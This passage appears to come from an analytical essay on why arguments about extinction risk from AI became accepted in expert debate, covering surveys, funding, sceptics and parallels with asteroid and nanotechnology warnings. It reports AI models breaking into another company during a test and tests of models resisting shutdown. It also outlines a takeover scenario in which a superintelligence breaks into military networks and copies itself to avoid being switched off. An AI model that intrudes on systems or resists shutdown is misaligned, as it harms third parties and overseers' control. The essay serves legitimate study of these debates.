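Experts disagree even on how much of the first step has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews poll thought AI could already match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while 52.4 per cent thought this would take a fundamental breakthrough.

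### Near dates

The claim that a catastrophe could come within months or a very few years has the weakest standing. It became much more prominent in the autumn of 2026. For most of the previous two years the people who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr summarised, until OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. (AI Impacts had collected its highest median so far in December 2024, inside that quiet period, so press attention is a poor guide to what researchers think.)

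In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). By November, Christiano, who also sat on OpenAI's board, was saying there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes forecasts for the coming spring as outliers even among people who fear extinction, most of whom think in terms of a few years. It also describes these people as a small world, and two of the three people it quotes are married to each other.

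The near dates depend on Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion, which the restated research problems had left out. AI Impacts asked in 2022 and 2023 whether AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent put the chance at 50%. Many AI researchers therefore treat the mechanism as admissible, and the dispute is over whether it has begun.

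On 5 November 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on eleven weeks they had spent at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published report, saying it would help competitors. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Hardly anyone outside the two organisations could find a mistake in METR's estimate, whereas outsiders can rerun a shutdown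 test with a few sentences changed, as Google DeepMind's team did.

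## Whom and what do the present rules exclude?

Foucault expected a discipline to keep excluding even after it had admitted something new. He describes it as setting its limits by constantly reapplying its rules, so when the limits move, other people and claims should fall outside them. By 2023 a researcher could publish on human extinction and remain respectable. If Foucault is right, the debate since then excludes others, most likely sceptics who find the extinction argument poor, researchers who study the harms AI already causes, and people who think extinction almost certain or want AI development to stop.

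A person who loses an argument has still taken part in the debate. Suppose an engineer submits a paper claiming that chatbots will never resist shutdown. A reviewer who finds a fault in the experiment has answered the claim. An editor who returns the paper unread has ignored it, perhaps only because she has forty others to read. A reviewer who rejects it because the engineer works for a chatbot company has disqualified the claim on the basis of who made it. Disqualification is the clearest case of exclusion. Neglect is exclusion only when it regularly falls on one kind of claim and nobody can give a reason for it that concerns the claim itself.

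### Sceptics as "deniers"

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of scepticism about AI risk, which he later revised with Ambartsoumean, takes its vocabulary from the dispute over climate change. He defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt "that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". In principle, he reserves "deniers" for people who reject even the risks of systems already in use. He thinks "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. Yet right after describing the deniers, he gives the example of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which took nearer-term problems seriously.

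The comparison with climate change also requires a consensus. Yampolskiy says there is one in the AI safety community "and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. The best known, from 2015, does not mention extinction. People also tend to join the safety community because they are already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of climate scientists, who have more than a century of temperature records.

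Yampolskiy complains that the public listens to the wrong experts. He argues that most people who build AI are not experts on its safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. He has a point, but his rule can exclude people who studied the extinction argument and rejected it. Suppose two computer scientists studied it in 2010. One found it weak and returned to computer vision, while the other found it convincing and moved into safety research. Only the second now counts as an expert under Yampolskiy's rule, so the experts will agree whatever the merits of the argument. Before 2014, AI researchers could use a similar rule to dismiss the argument's supporters as philosophers and futurists.

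Yampolskiy's treatment of Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, shows how such a rule can exclude an argument. Shermer objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of conditions, and that the failure of any one of them prevents the disaster. Yampolskiy quotes this to illustrate "professional skeptics", who he says are predisposed to question everything. But the objection is an argument, and anyone can put it into numbers. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 33 per cent chance. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the figure is 3 per cent.

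Yampolskiy could reply, as he says elsewhere in the paper, that there are countless routes to a dangerous AI, so blocking one leaves the others open. This reply helps him less if the routes share a weak step, such as the assumption that nobody could contain the system. He answers other objections directly. When people say that superintelligence is centuries away, he replies that making it safe may take even longer. He therefore answers sceptics as well as disqualifying them, and he also calls them "very smart, ethical human beings".

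### The sceptics' case

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics have had plenty of room in newspapers but have published little scholarly work. They name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the few exceptions. Sceptics may have submitted few papers rather than had many rejected, since a researcher who regards extinction by AI as science fiction has little reason to spend months refuting it. Swoboda and colleagues mention no rejected manuscripts.

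They set out the sceptics' arguments themselves, as premises and conclusions, and say they aim for a plausible reconstruction rather than an exact account of any critic's view. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. For both reasons, their versions are worth comparing with what sceptics wrote.

According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence could destroy humanity only after people had missed several chances to stop it. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it gain access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems depend on people to mine metals, maintain power stations and make chips. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep people alive, much as people have reason to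 preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but even then people might not recognise a dangerous model in time, and competing companies would have reasons to play down the danger. They note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023, although the response to one letter is weak evidence of what companies would do in an emergency.

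This reply depends largely on the definition. A system that surpassed people at every intellectual task would still not own a mine or a chip factory, so it would need people to work for it until the economy was automated. Richards and colleagues had also foreseen the point about persuasion, and they recommend fighting the deception that AI already makes possible. That is sensible but may not prepare anyone for a much more capable manipulator. Neither side has settled the matter, but both have addressed the other's claims.

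Another argument, from human frailty, is that AI threatens humanity only where people are careless, selfish or ill-informed, and that because reducing those failings is worthwhile anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues object that several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination of results. If a defender counts the failure to foresee this as a frailty too, then every accident with any technology comes from frailty, and the argument gives no guidance on which failings to tackle. Finding that out may require the research on takeover that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. This convincingly answers the claim that such research is hardly needed, but it doesn't settle how much of it to fund.

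By 2026 sceptics were also publishing their own case in peer-reviewed papers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control to machine consciousness or similar mental states, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The basic risk argument does not depend on such claims, so the criticism weakens those papers more than the argument itself. The review's search terms, which included "existential risk" and "human extinction", probably also missed technical work that does not use such phrases.

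Bareis and colleagues also judge speakers. They call Nick Bostrom a controversial academic and attribute the spread of alarm to a group of Silicon Valley figures. They even credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance faster. They have evidently put opponents in the same camp because they sort people by their associates.

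### Do warnings of extinction displace work on present harms?

The remaining argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions, false information and the loss of privacy. On this view, it does so by raising investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, turning companies' public statements towards the future and leading politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist.

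Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. They accept that some trade-offs may exist but find the claim of distraction largely unsupported.

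Their reconstruction is harder to defend than what the sceptics wrote. The argument from Richards and colleagues does not depend on any of the four effects. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems, so making one problem a global priority pushes another down the list. They do not ask for research on extinction risk from AI to stop, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The dispute is about limited attention, and in principle people could settle it by looking at where money and working hours go.

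The best experiment on the subject tests the narrower question of whether warnings about extinction reduce people's concern about AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

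One of the three studies hinted at distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the next, larger study. But reading five headlines in a survey is different from hearing about extinction for three years as a legislator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

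Counts of research papers are slightly more direct evidence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics and 609 with both. The near-equal counts don't suggest that safety has driven ethics out of the conferences, although ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, and much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. The two fields together made up about 6 per cent of the papers, so they compete for researchers' time far more with other topics than with each other.

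Policymakers can also decline to focus on extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract from nearer problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The article itself objects that both sets of concerns come from rich countries. In its view, wealthy parties in the global North concentrate on future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. Its example is disinformation campaigns in Kenya, which predate today's language models. If it is right, people in poorer countries may be left out of discussions of present harms as well as extinction.

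### Safety and ethics

The quarrel over distraction has helped divide AI safety from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same type, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The fields are less separate than these figures suggest, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both, although a single term was enough to count an author in this group.

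The two fields work apart, and they also appear to respond little to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field, and checked a sample of the classifications themselves. The model classified 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement". Another 72 papers mentioned the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing them in depth, 59 were attempts to connect the two fields, and 32 were attempts to discredit the other side.

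Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show that an omission is deliberate. A paper on why a classifier fails on blurred photographs has no reason to discuss racial justice, so leaving it out is ordinary specialisation. Ignoring the other field is stronger evidence of refusal in a paper on whose values an AI system should follow, since both fields study that question. The fields meet most often on this subject, and about a third of the papers that either connect them or attack the other one deal with moral reasoning or with teaching systems what people want.

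Of the 32 hostile papers, roughly 26 came from ethics and six from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this mode "radical confrontation", but some of these papers do answer a claim. One argues that fears of losing control presuppose abilities that deployed systems often lack. That is an objection to the first step of the risk argument, and a safety researcher can reply with evidence of what newer systems do.

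Roytburg and Miller report that engineers find ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" hard to turn into changes to a model. In Foucault's terms, such calls lack the discipline's instruments. The engineers' complaint may be a fair request for precision, like the one Amodei and colleagues made in 2016 about speculation on superintelligence. But it becomes a barrier when the harm has no technical remedy, for instance when a welfare office uses a technically sound system for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

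The present rules may also exclude some research methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as trials, interviews and fieldwork. Respondents across the disciplines valued such research more than they practised it. Technical researchers favoured it less strongly than social researchers and collaborated least with other disciplines.

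Interviewees gave some good reasons for caution. They had seen badly controlled trials and poor measures of trust in AI, and developers update their models too often for anyone to test every version on people. After losing a grant, one researcher abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Other reasons had nothing to do with the evidence. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". Another participant suspected safety researchers of prejudice against work from traditional universities, which would reverse the old prejudice against independent institutes.

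Bo and colleagues recruited interviewees mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and those who agreed were probably already interested in human research, so the study cannot establish how common such prejudice is. It does show that valid worries about method and judgements about the researcher can exist in the same field. An outsider who reads only the published papers could not tell them apart.

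### Near-certain doom and calls for a halt

Surveyed researchers give median estimates of the danger between 5 and 10 per cent, but some proponents go much further. Roytburg and Miller summarise Eliezer Yudkowsky as claiming that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Critics need no special rule to reject this claim. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction by the five-step route at 99 per cent must be about 99.8 per cent sure of each step on average. Someone who gives one step a 70 per cent chance cannot go above 70 per cent for the whole, though they may still be very frightened. A near-certain forecast should therefore be easier to contest on its content than the claim that the risk is worth studying.

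Critics have attacked the forecasters instead of their claims. Yampolskiy collected the terms they used up to 2021. Some, such as "unrealistic" and "vacuous", apply to the claim and could introduce an argument. Others, such as "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies", apply only to people. "Crazy" and "crypto-religious" come closest to Foucault's division between reason and madness. Yampolskiy did not count how often anyone used these terms, so his list is evidence of a habit but not of how common it is. He also reports a response closer to prohibition. After he and a co-author described how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such a publication might affect funding for AI research.

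"Doomer" is a more recent and very broad label. In a 2024 headline, Politico described Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, as tearing into the "AI doomerism" of Rishi Sunak. As prime minister, Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit, whose declaration does not mention extinction. If the label fits both Sunak and Yudkowsky, readers can learn almost nothing from it about what either man predicts. "Denier" is a similar label for people on the other side of the debate. Bristow and colleagues, with the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter in mind, warn that pushing people into two opposed groups makes destructive conflict more likely.

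Mainstream supporters have been treated this way too. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), who had spoken at the 2017 Asilomar conference, objects in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that benefits technology firms. He also objects that they had no comparable body of expertise behind them when they dismissed researchers such as Stuart Russell. Even if the firms do benefit, that would not show a mistake in Russell's reasoning.

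The speaker does matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Price allows for this when he says that good procedures filter out attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Anyone can check the off-switch game without knowing who devised it. But when an insider predicts a disaster within six months, based partly on what he has seen inside a company, outsiders have to ask how reliable he is and what he stands to gain. The same goes for an insider who offers reassurance. These questions are fair because the evidence is private, and publishing it would make most of them unnecessary.

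Proposals to stop AI development have received less consideration than forecasts of extinction. Richards and colleagues mention a halt to argue against people who fear extinction. If researchers found the danger plausible, they ask, why not stop all AI research and bomb the data centres? They suspect that most AI researchers would refuse, and infer that these researchers think extinction very unlikely. The inference is weak. A researcher may put the risk at 5 per cent and oppose a halt because she expects other countries to carry on, or because she thinks AI will save more lives than it endangers. The argument also has no force against people like Yudkowsky, who accept the conclusion and want development to stop. In this passage, Richards and colleagues treat a halt as too absurd to need its benefits and harms weighed. They do not answer the proposal, but they do not disqualify the people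 who make it either.

### When is a limit justified?

No field can examine everything, and Richards and colleagues are right that a claim does not deserve attention merely because it is frightening. They point out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing a strike because one is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

Price proposes that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the bar should be for taking it seriously. Emergency departments already work this way. They examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is worse than running many needless tests. Criminal courts instead set a high bar for conviction, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. For AI, Price suggests the rough standard of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one in 10,000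 chance of losing eight billion people would amount to 800,000 expected deaths, so even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has a reason to want the argument checked.

Richards and colleagues object that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, this kind of reasoning lets even the smallest probability of it outweigh every other problem, as the threat of hell is supposed to do in Pascal's wager. Price answers a similar objection by saying that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, and that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This answer works only if there is some agreement on who the experts are, and Yampolskiy and his opponents disagree about that.

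Price's principle supports a low bar only for examining a danger. A halt to AI development would be costly if the danger turned out to be small, so it needs more evidence than a research grant does. The principle could also become unfair to sceptics if people took it to mean that only proof of safety counts. A sceptic who gives good reasons to lower an estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent has changed how much it would be sensible to spend on the danger, even without showing that it is negligible.

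Whether a limit is justified therefore depends both on how much harm a mistake would do and on whether the people it excludes can find out how to be admitted. If a reviewer rejects a trial for lacking a control group, the researcher can add one and resubmit. No change to her study would have helped the woman who feared for her standing as a theorist. By this test, it is reasonable to demand that ethics researchers say what should change in a system, as long as a change in how an office uses the system would count. A rule that only safety researchers may judge AI risk is unreasonable if people have to share the field's conclusion to join it.

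A justified limit must also apply to both sides. Bareis and colleagues hold that scenarios of uncontrollable AI can be neither proven nor disproven, and that scholars can assess only how plausible they are. Researchers have tested some parts of the argument, such as whether a model resists shutdown, and the claim is too sweeping for those parts, but it is reasonable for the prediction of extinction as a whole. If policymakers should exclude that prediction for this reason, they should also exclude the prediction that people will always remain in control, which nobody can prove either.

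## Did evidence, money or reputation bring about the change?

AI risk arguments became admissible while AI systems were improving fast, donors were paying for research on the danger, famous scientists were talking about it, and researchers had begun to run experiments on parts of it. The dates can therefore seem to support any one of these explanations alone. Deciding first what each explanation predicts helps to separate them.

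### Four explanations

If researchers were responding to evidence, attention to AI risk should have risen when AI systems did something experts had thought was far off, even among people who were not paid to work on it. People who changed their minds should be able to name the systems that persuaded them.

If money was the cause, grants should instead have come before papers, most of the papers should have come from people with grants, and the work should dwindle if the donors leave. If reputation was the cause, researchers should have become more willing to discuss the subject once colleagues they admired did so, even if those colleagues had no new argument. And if researchers were only waiting for a version of the problem they could work on, the number of publications should have grown once one existed, especially on the parts that suited familiar methods.

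Foucault's account can include the explanation that AI risk arguments were admitted because they were restated, since he requires a discipline's statements to have suitable objects, instruments and a theoretical horizon. It is also compatible with an explanation based on money, because he says the will to truth relies on institutions such as laboratories and libraries, though he never asks who pays for them. Reputation fits less well. He lists speakers' qualifications among the limits on discourse, but he also claims that scientists' names stopped making their statements more credible in the seventeenth century. That claim is too strong if a famous researcher's opinion changed other researchers' minds.

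New AI systems may have changed experts' minds partly because the argument about AI risk was already in circulation. A program that beats people at Go is evidence about losing control only for someone who already connects capability with control. Similarly, Darwin got nearly Mendelian proportions in his snapdragons but saw no law in them. The simplest alternative to Foucault's account leaves out rules of debate and holds that experts ignored the danger while AI was weak and took notice when it became strong. It does not explain why they saw capability as evidence of danger.

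### Milestones and grants

Open Philanthropy, which had added money to Musk's grant programme in 2015, became the main philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Its grant records list $5.6 million for Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016, $30 million over three years for OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University. The Georgetown centre studies AI policy broadly, so counting its whole grant would overstate what Open Philanthropy spent on extinction risk. In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year for AI safety and other long-term causes.

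| Year | What AI systems did | Money and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A deep learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Academics in Cambridge founded CSER |
| 2014 | – | Google bought DeepMind; Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute |
| 2015 | A DeepMind system learned dozens of Atari games from the screen | Musk gave $10 million; he and others founded OpenAI |
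| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol | Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre |
| 2017 | – | Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs | Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown centre |
| 2020 | GPT-3 did new tasks after seeing a few examples | – |
| 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November | The Future Fund opened in February and collapsed in November |
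| 2023 | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March | Britain set up its AI Safety Institute |

Expert interest first grew between 2014 and 2016, about two years after deep learning's success with images. Donors and famous people were active in the same period, so the timing does not show whether evidence, money or reputation caused the growth. It does show that AlphaGo's win did not prompt the Puerto Rico conference, which took place 14 months earlier, and that Open Philanthropy's large grants did not start the technical work. Russell had been speaking on the subject for about three years before his centre received its grant, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also came out before then.

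But the donor was close to the researchers who restated the arguments. According to Open Philanthropy's record of the OpenAI grant, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, were technical advisers to the funder. They also shared a house with its director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties make it hard to separate the effect of funding the research from the effect of restating the arguments in these years.

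The AI Impacts surveys provide a better test, because they reach many researchers without such ties. The share who put Russell's version of the problem in the top two grades of importance rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, then slipped a little in 2023. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey in the summer, before ChatGPT existed and only months after the Future Fund opened, so neither can explain the rise. The restated problems, the earlier grants and GPT-3 all came at the right time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. New systems seem to have changed researchers' timetables more than their view of whether the problem mattered. (The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, so the small fall may mean nothing.)

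People who already believed in the danger also reacted to new systems. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study posted on Less Wrong, used a text classifier to track how its community framed AI risk. The discussion shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and shifted again, though less, after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the community had not split into camps. The timing fits evidence better than money as the cause, although a famous product also brings press coverage. The study also measures what people wrote about rather than what they believed.

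### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had played down the danger in 2015, said they had been wrong about how soon it might arrive.

Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He told interviewers he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had spent years trying to make artificial networks learn more like the brain because he assumed the brain's method was better. Large language models made him doubt this, because they held far more general knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a brain has. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool the results by sharing their connection strengths, which is much faster than people explaining things to one another in words.

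Bengio also cited ChatGPT and its successor as reasons for changing his view. He had expected human-level AI to take many decades or longer, but came to think it might take only years or a couple of decades. He wrote about how psychologically difficult it is to accept that one's own work might do serious harm.

These are the reasons we would expect if evidence brought about the change. Both men had known the arguments for years, neither needed a donor, and both named the systems that had changed their minds. Andrew Ng had argued in 2015 that human-level AI was distant because translation systems learned so inefficiently, and Hinton now drew the opposite conclusion from better systems. But the two men's reasons mostly concern the first step of the AI risk argument, whether highly capable systems will exist. Neither based his change of mind on an experiment in which a system had resisted correction.

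After Hinton and Bengio had spoken, a researcher who would not have raised extinction at a conference in 2021 could cite two of the most respected people in the field. Hinton and Bengio may therefore have changed their minds because of evidence, and their reputations may then have made others feel safer discussing the subject.

### How money built a community

The best-known study of the community behind much of this research is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They trace the community to several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. They use the concept of "epistemic culture", meaning the shared practices by which a group produces knowledge, to examine web forums and career advising, forecasting,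 safety research, and prize competitions.

They contend that in these places recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Forecasts can also serve both recruitment and research. A prediction that dangerous AI is ten years away is a claim about the world and a reason for a student to change careers. A prize rewards an answer, and the winner meets the people who chose the question. The Future Fund, for instance, was willing to pay critics, but it set the question and the terms. In September 2022 it offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger.

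Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and do not closely examine parallel ones, so their study cannot show that this community is more closed than others. Cancer researchers, for example, also recruit students, share moral aims and compete for prizes. Describing how a community sustains itself also cannot establish what would have happened without the money.

FTX's bankruptcy provides a rough test of money's role. Ahmed and colleagues say that the Future Fund's money helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The fund dissolved that November, yet they found the community "still going strong", and public and official interest grew enormously in 2023. This growth evidently did not require continued FTX money. However, other donors kept giving, and the people trained through earlier grants kept their knowledge.

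Money explains where much of the work took place. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A donor can pay someone to write for a forum without a journal's approval, which enlarges the field but does not oblige anyone outside it to read the work.

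Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue in which Ahmed and colleagues published, make a broader claim about money. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Such a limit is close to Foucault's prohibition, and it may well explain why computer scientists write little about their employers' power. It explains less well why arguments about extinction entered expert debate, because the industrialists disagreed about the danger. Yann LeCun dismissed it while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen attacked people who warned of it.

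### Did companies promote the fear to avoid regulation?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a more specific charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. He compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer health findings by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse by directing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only AI's makers can control it.

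Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the Act. He adds that Musk had used a similar trick before, promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for high-speed rail in California.

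Other facts support part of this. Musk registered a new AI company in the same month as the pause letter. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften parts of the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

But the charge does not explain where the arguments came from, since Good and Wiener made them decades before these companies existed. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI and when he had no language model to protect from regulation, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Kayser-Bril also says that American government documents, such as those from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the White House's main report on AI that year described a scenario in which people lost control of their destiny or died out, though it concluded that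 such worries should have little effect on current policy.

Talking about extinction would also have been a poor strategy for avoiding regulation, because it gave legislators a reason to regulate a company's most valuable product. The final AI Act placed additional duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble mentions problems of controlling them. When California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

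Kayser-Bril suggests that executives "perhaps" agreed on a plan in secret, but he thinks it more likely that they saw that the story was powerful and used it. This weaker claim is plausible for some companies, but it concerns how they used an argument that was already admissible. A company can also exploit a warning that its executives sincerely believe.

### Asteroids: a warning that gained official programmes

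Other once-marginal warnings can help separate the four explanations. People found it easy to laugh at the idea that an asteroid might destroy civilisation. *Planetary defence* quotes the international lawyer James Green, who says that excited reports of harmless near misses make it easy to leave the subject to "science fiction fans and conspiracy theorists".

Evidence changed this gradually. *Rocking our world?* (spiked, 2002) recounts how the Moon landings confirmed that impacts, not volcanoes, had made the lunar craters. In 1980 a group led by the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, although nobody had yet identified the crater. Geologists identified it in Mexico about ten years later, and in July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter.

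The warning also had prestigious supporters. According to a 1994 article by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, the impact that killed the dinosaurs probably burned vegetation across the globe, darkened the sky until plants used more energy than they stored, and temporarily cooled the planet by 10°C or more. They added that a much smaller impact would still seriously threaten civilisation.

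Money and interests also played a part. Mellor (2007) argues in *Colliding Worlds* that a small group of astronomers promoted the threat and repeatedly met weapons scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. In her view, stories in which technology saves the world drew the astronomers towards military solutions. The weapons scientists had obvious reasons to welcome a new target as the Cold War ended. These interests help to explain which remedies people discussed, but the comet impact on Jupiter was evidence independent of them.

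Asteroid researchers also had a task that they could finish. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Each discovery let astronomers calculate an orbit and remove most of the doubt about that object. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) discusses asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers first gave a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled the collision out within months. Researchers have had no way to correct a forecast of human extinction from AI that quickly.

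Official programmes followed. NASA opened a planetary defence office in 2016, and in 2022 its DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which Deudney (2023) considers a possible turning point for humanity's survival. But admission to expert debate did not make the danger seem urgent. In *Heaven Can't Wait*, Marks (2015) writes that people now generally recognise the risk, but quotes NASA's administrator telling Congress in 2013 that it was not a near-term worry.

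### Nanotechnology: a warning that stayed outside

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. He warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, became a large and well-funded field, but this warning did not become part of its normal work.

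Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley objected that an assembler would need several tiny "fingers" to control a reaction, and that these would not fit in the space available and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had proposed no such fingers, and that enzymes and other machinery in living cells already build complex molecules. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. These are chemical arguments, so chemists did treat part of the claim as admissible.

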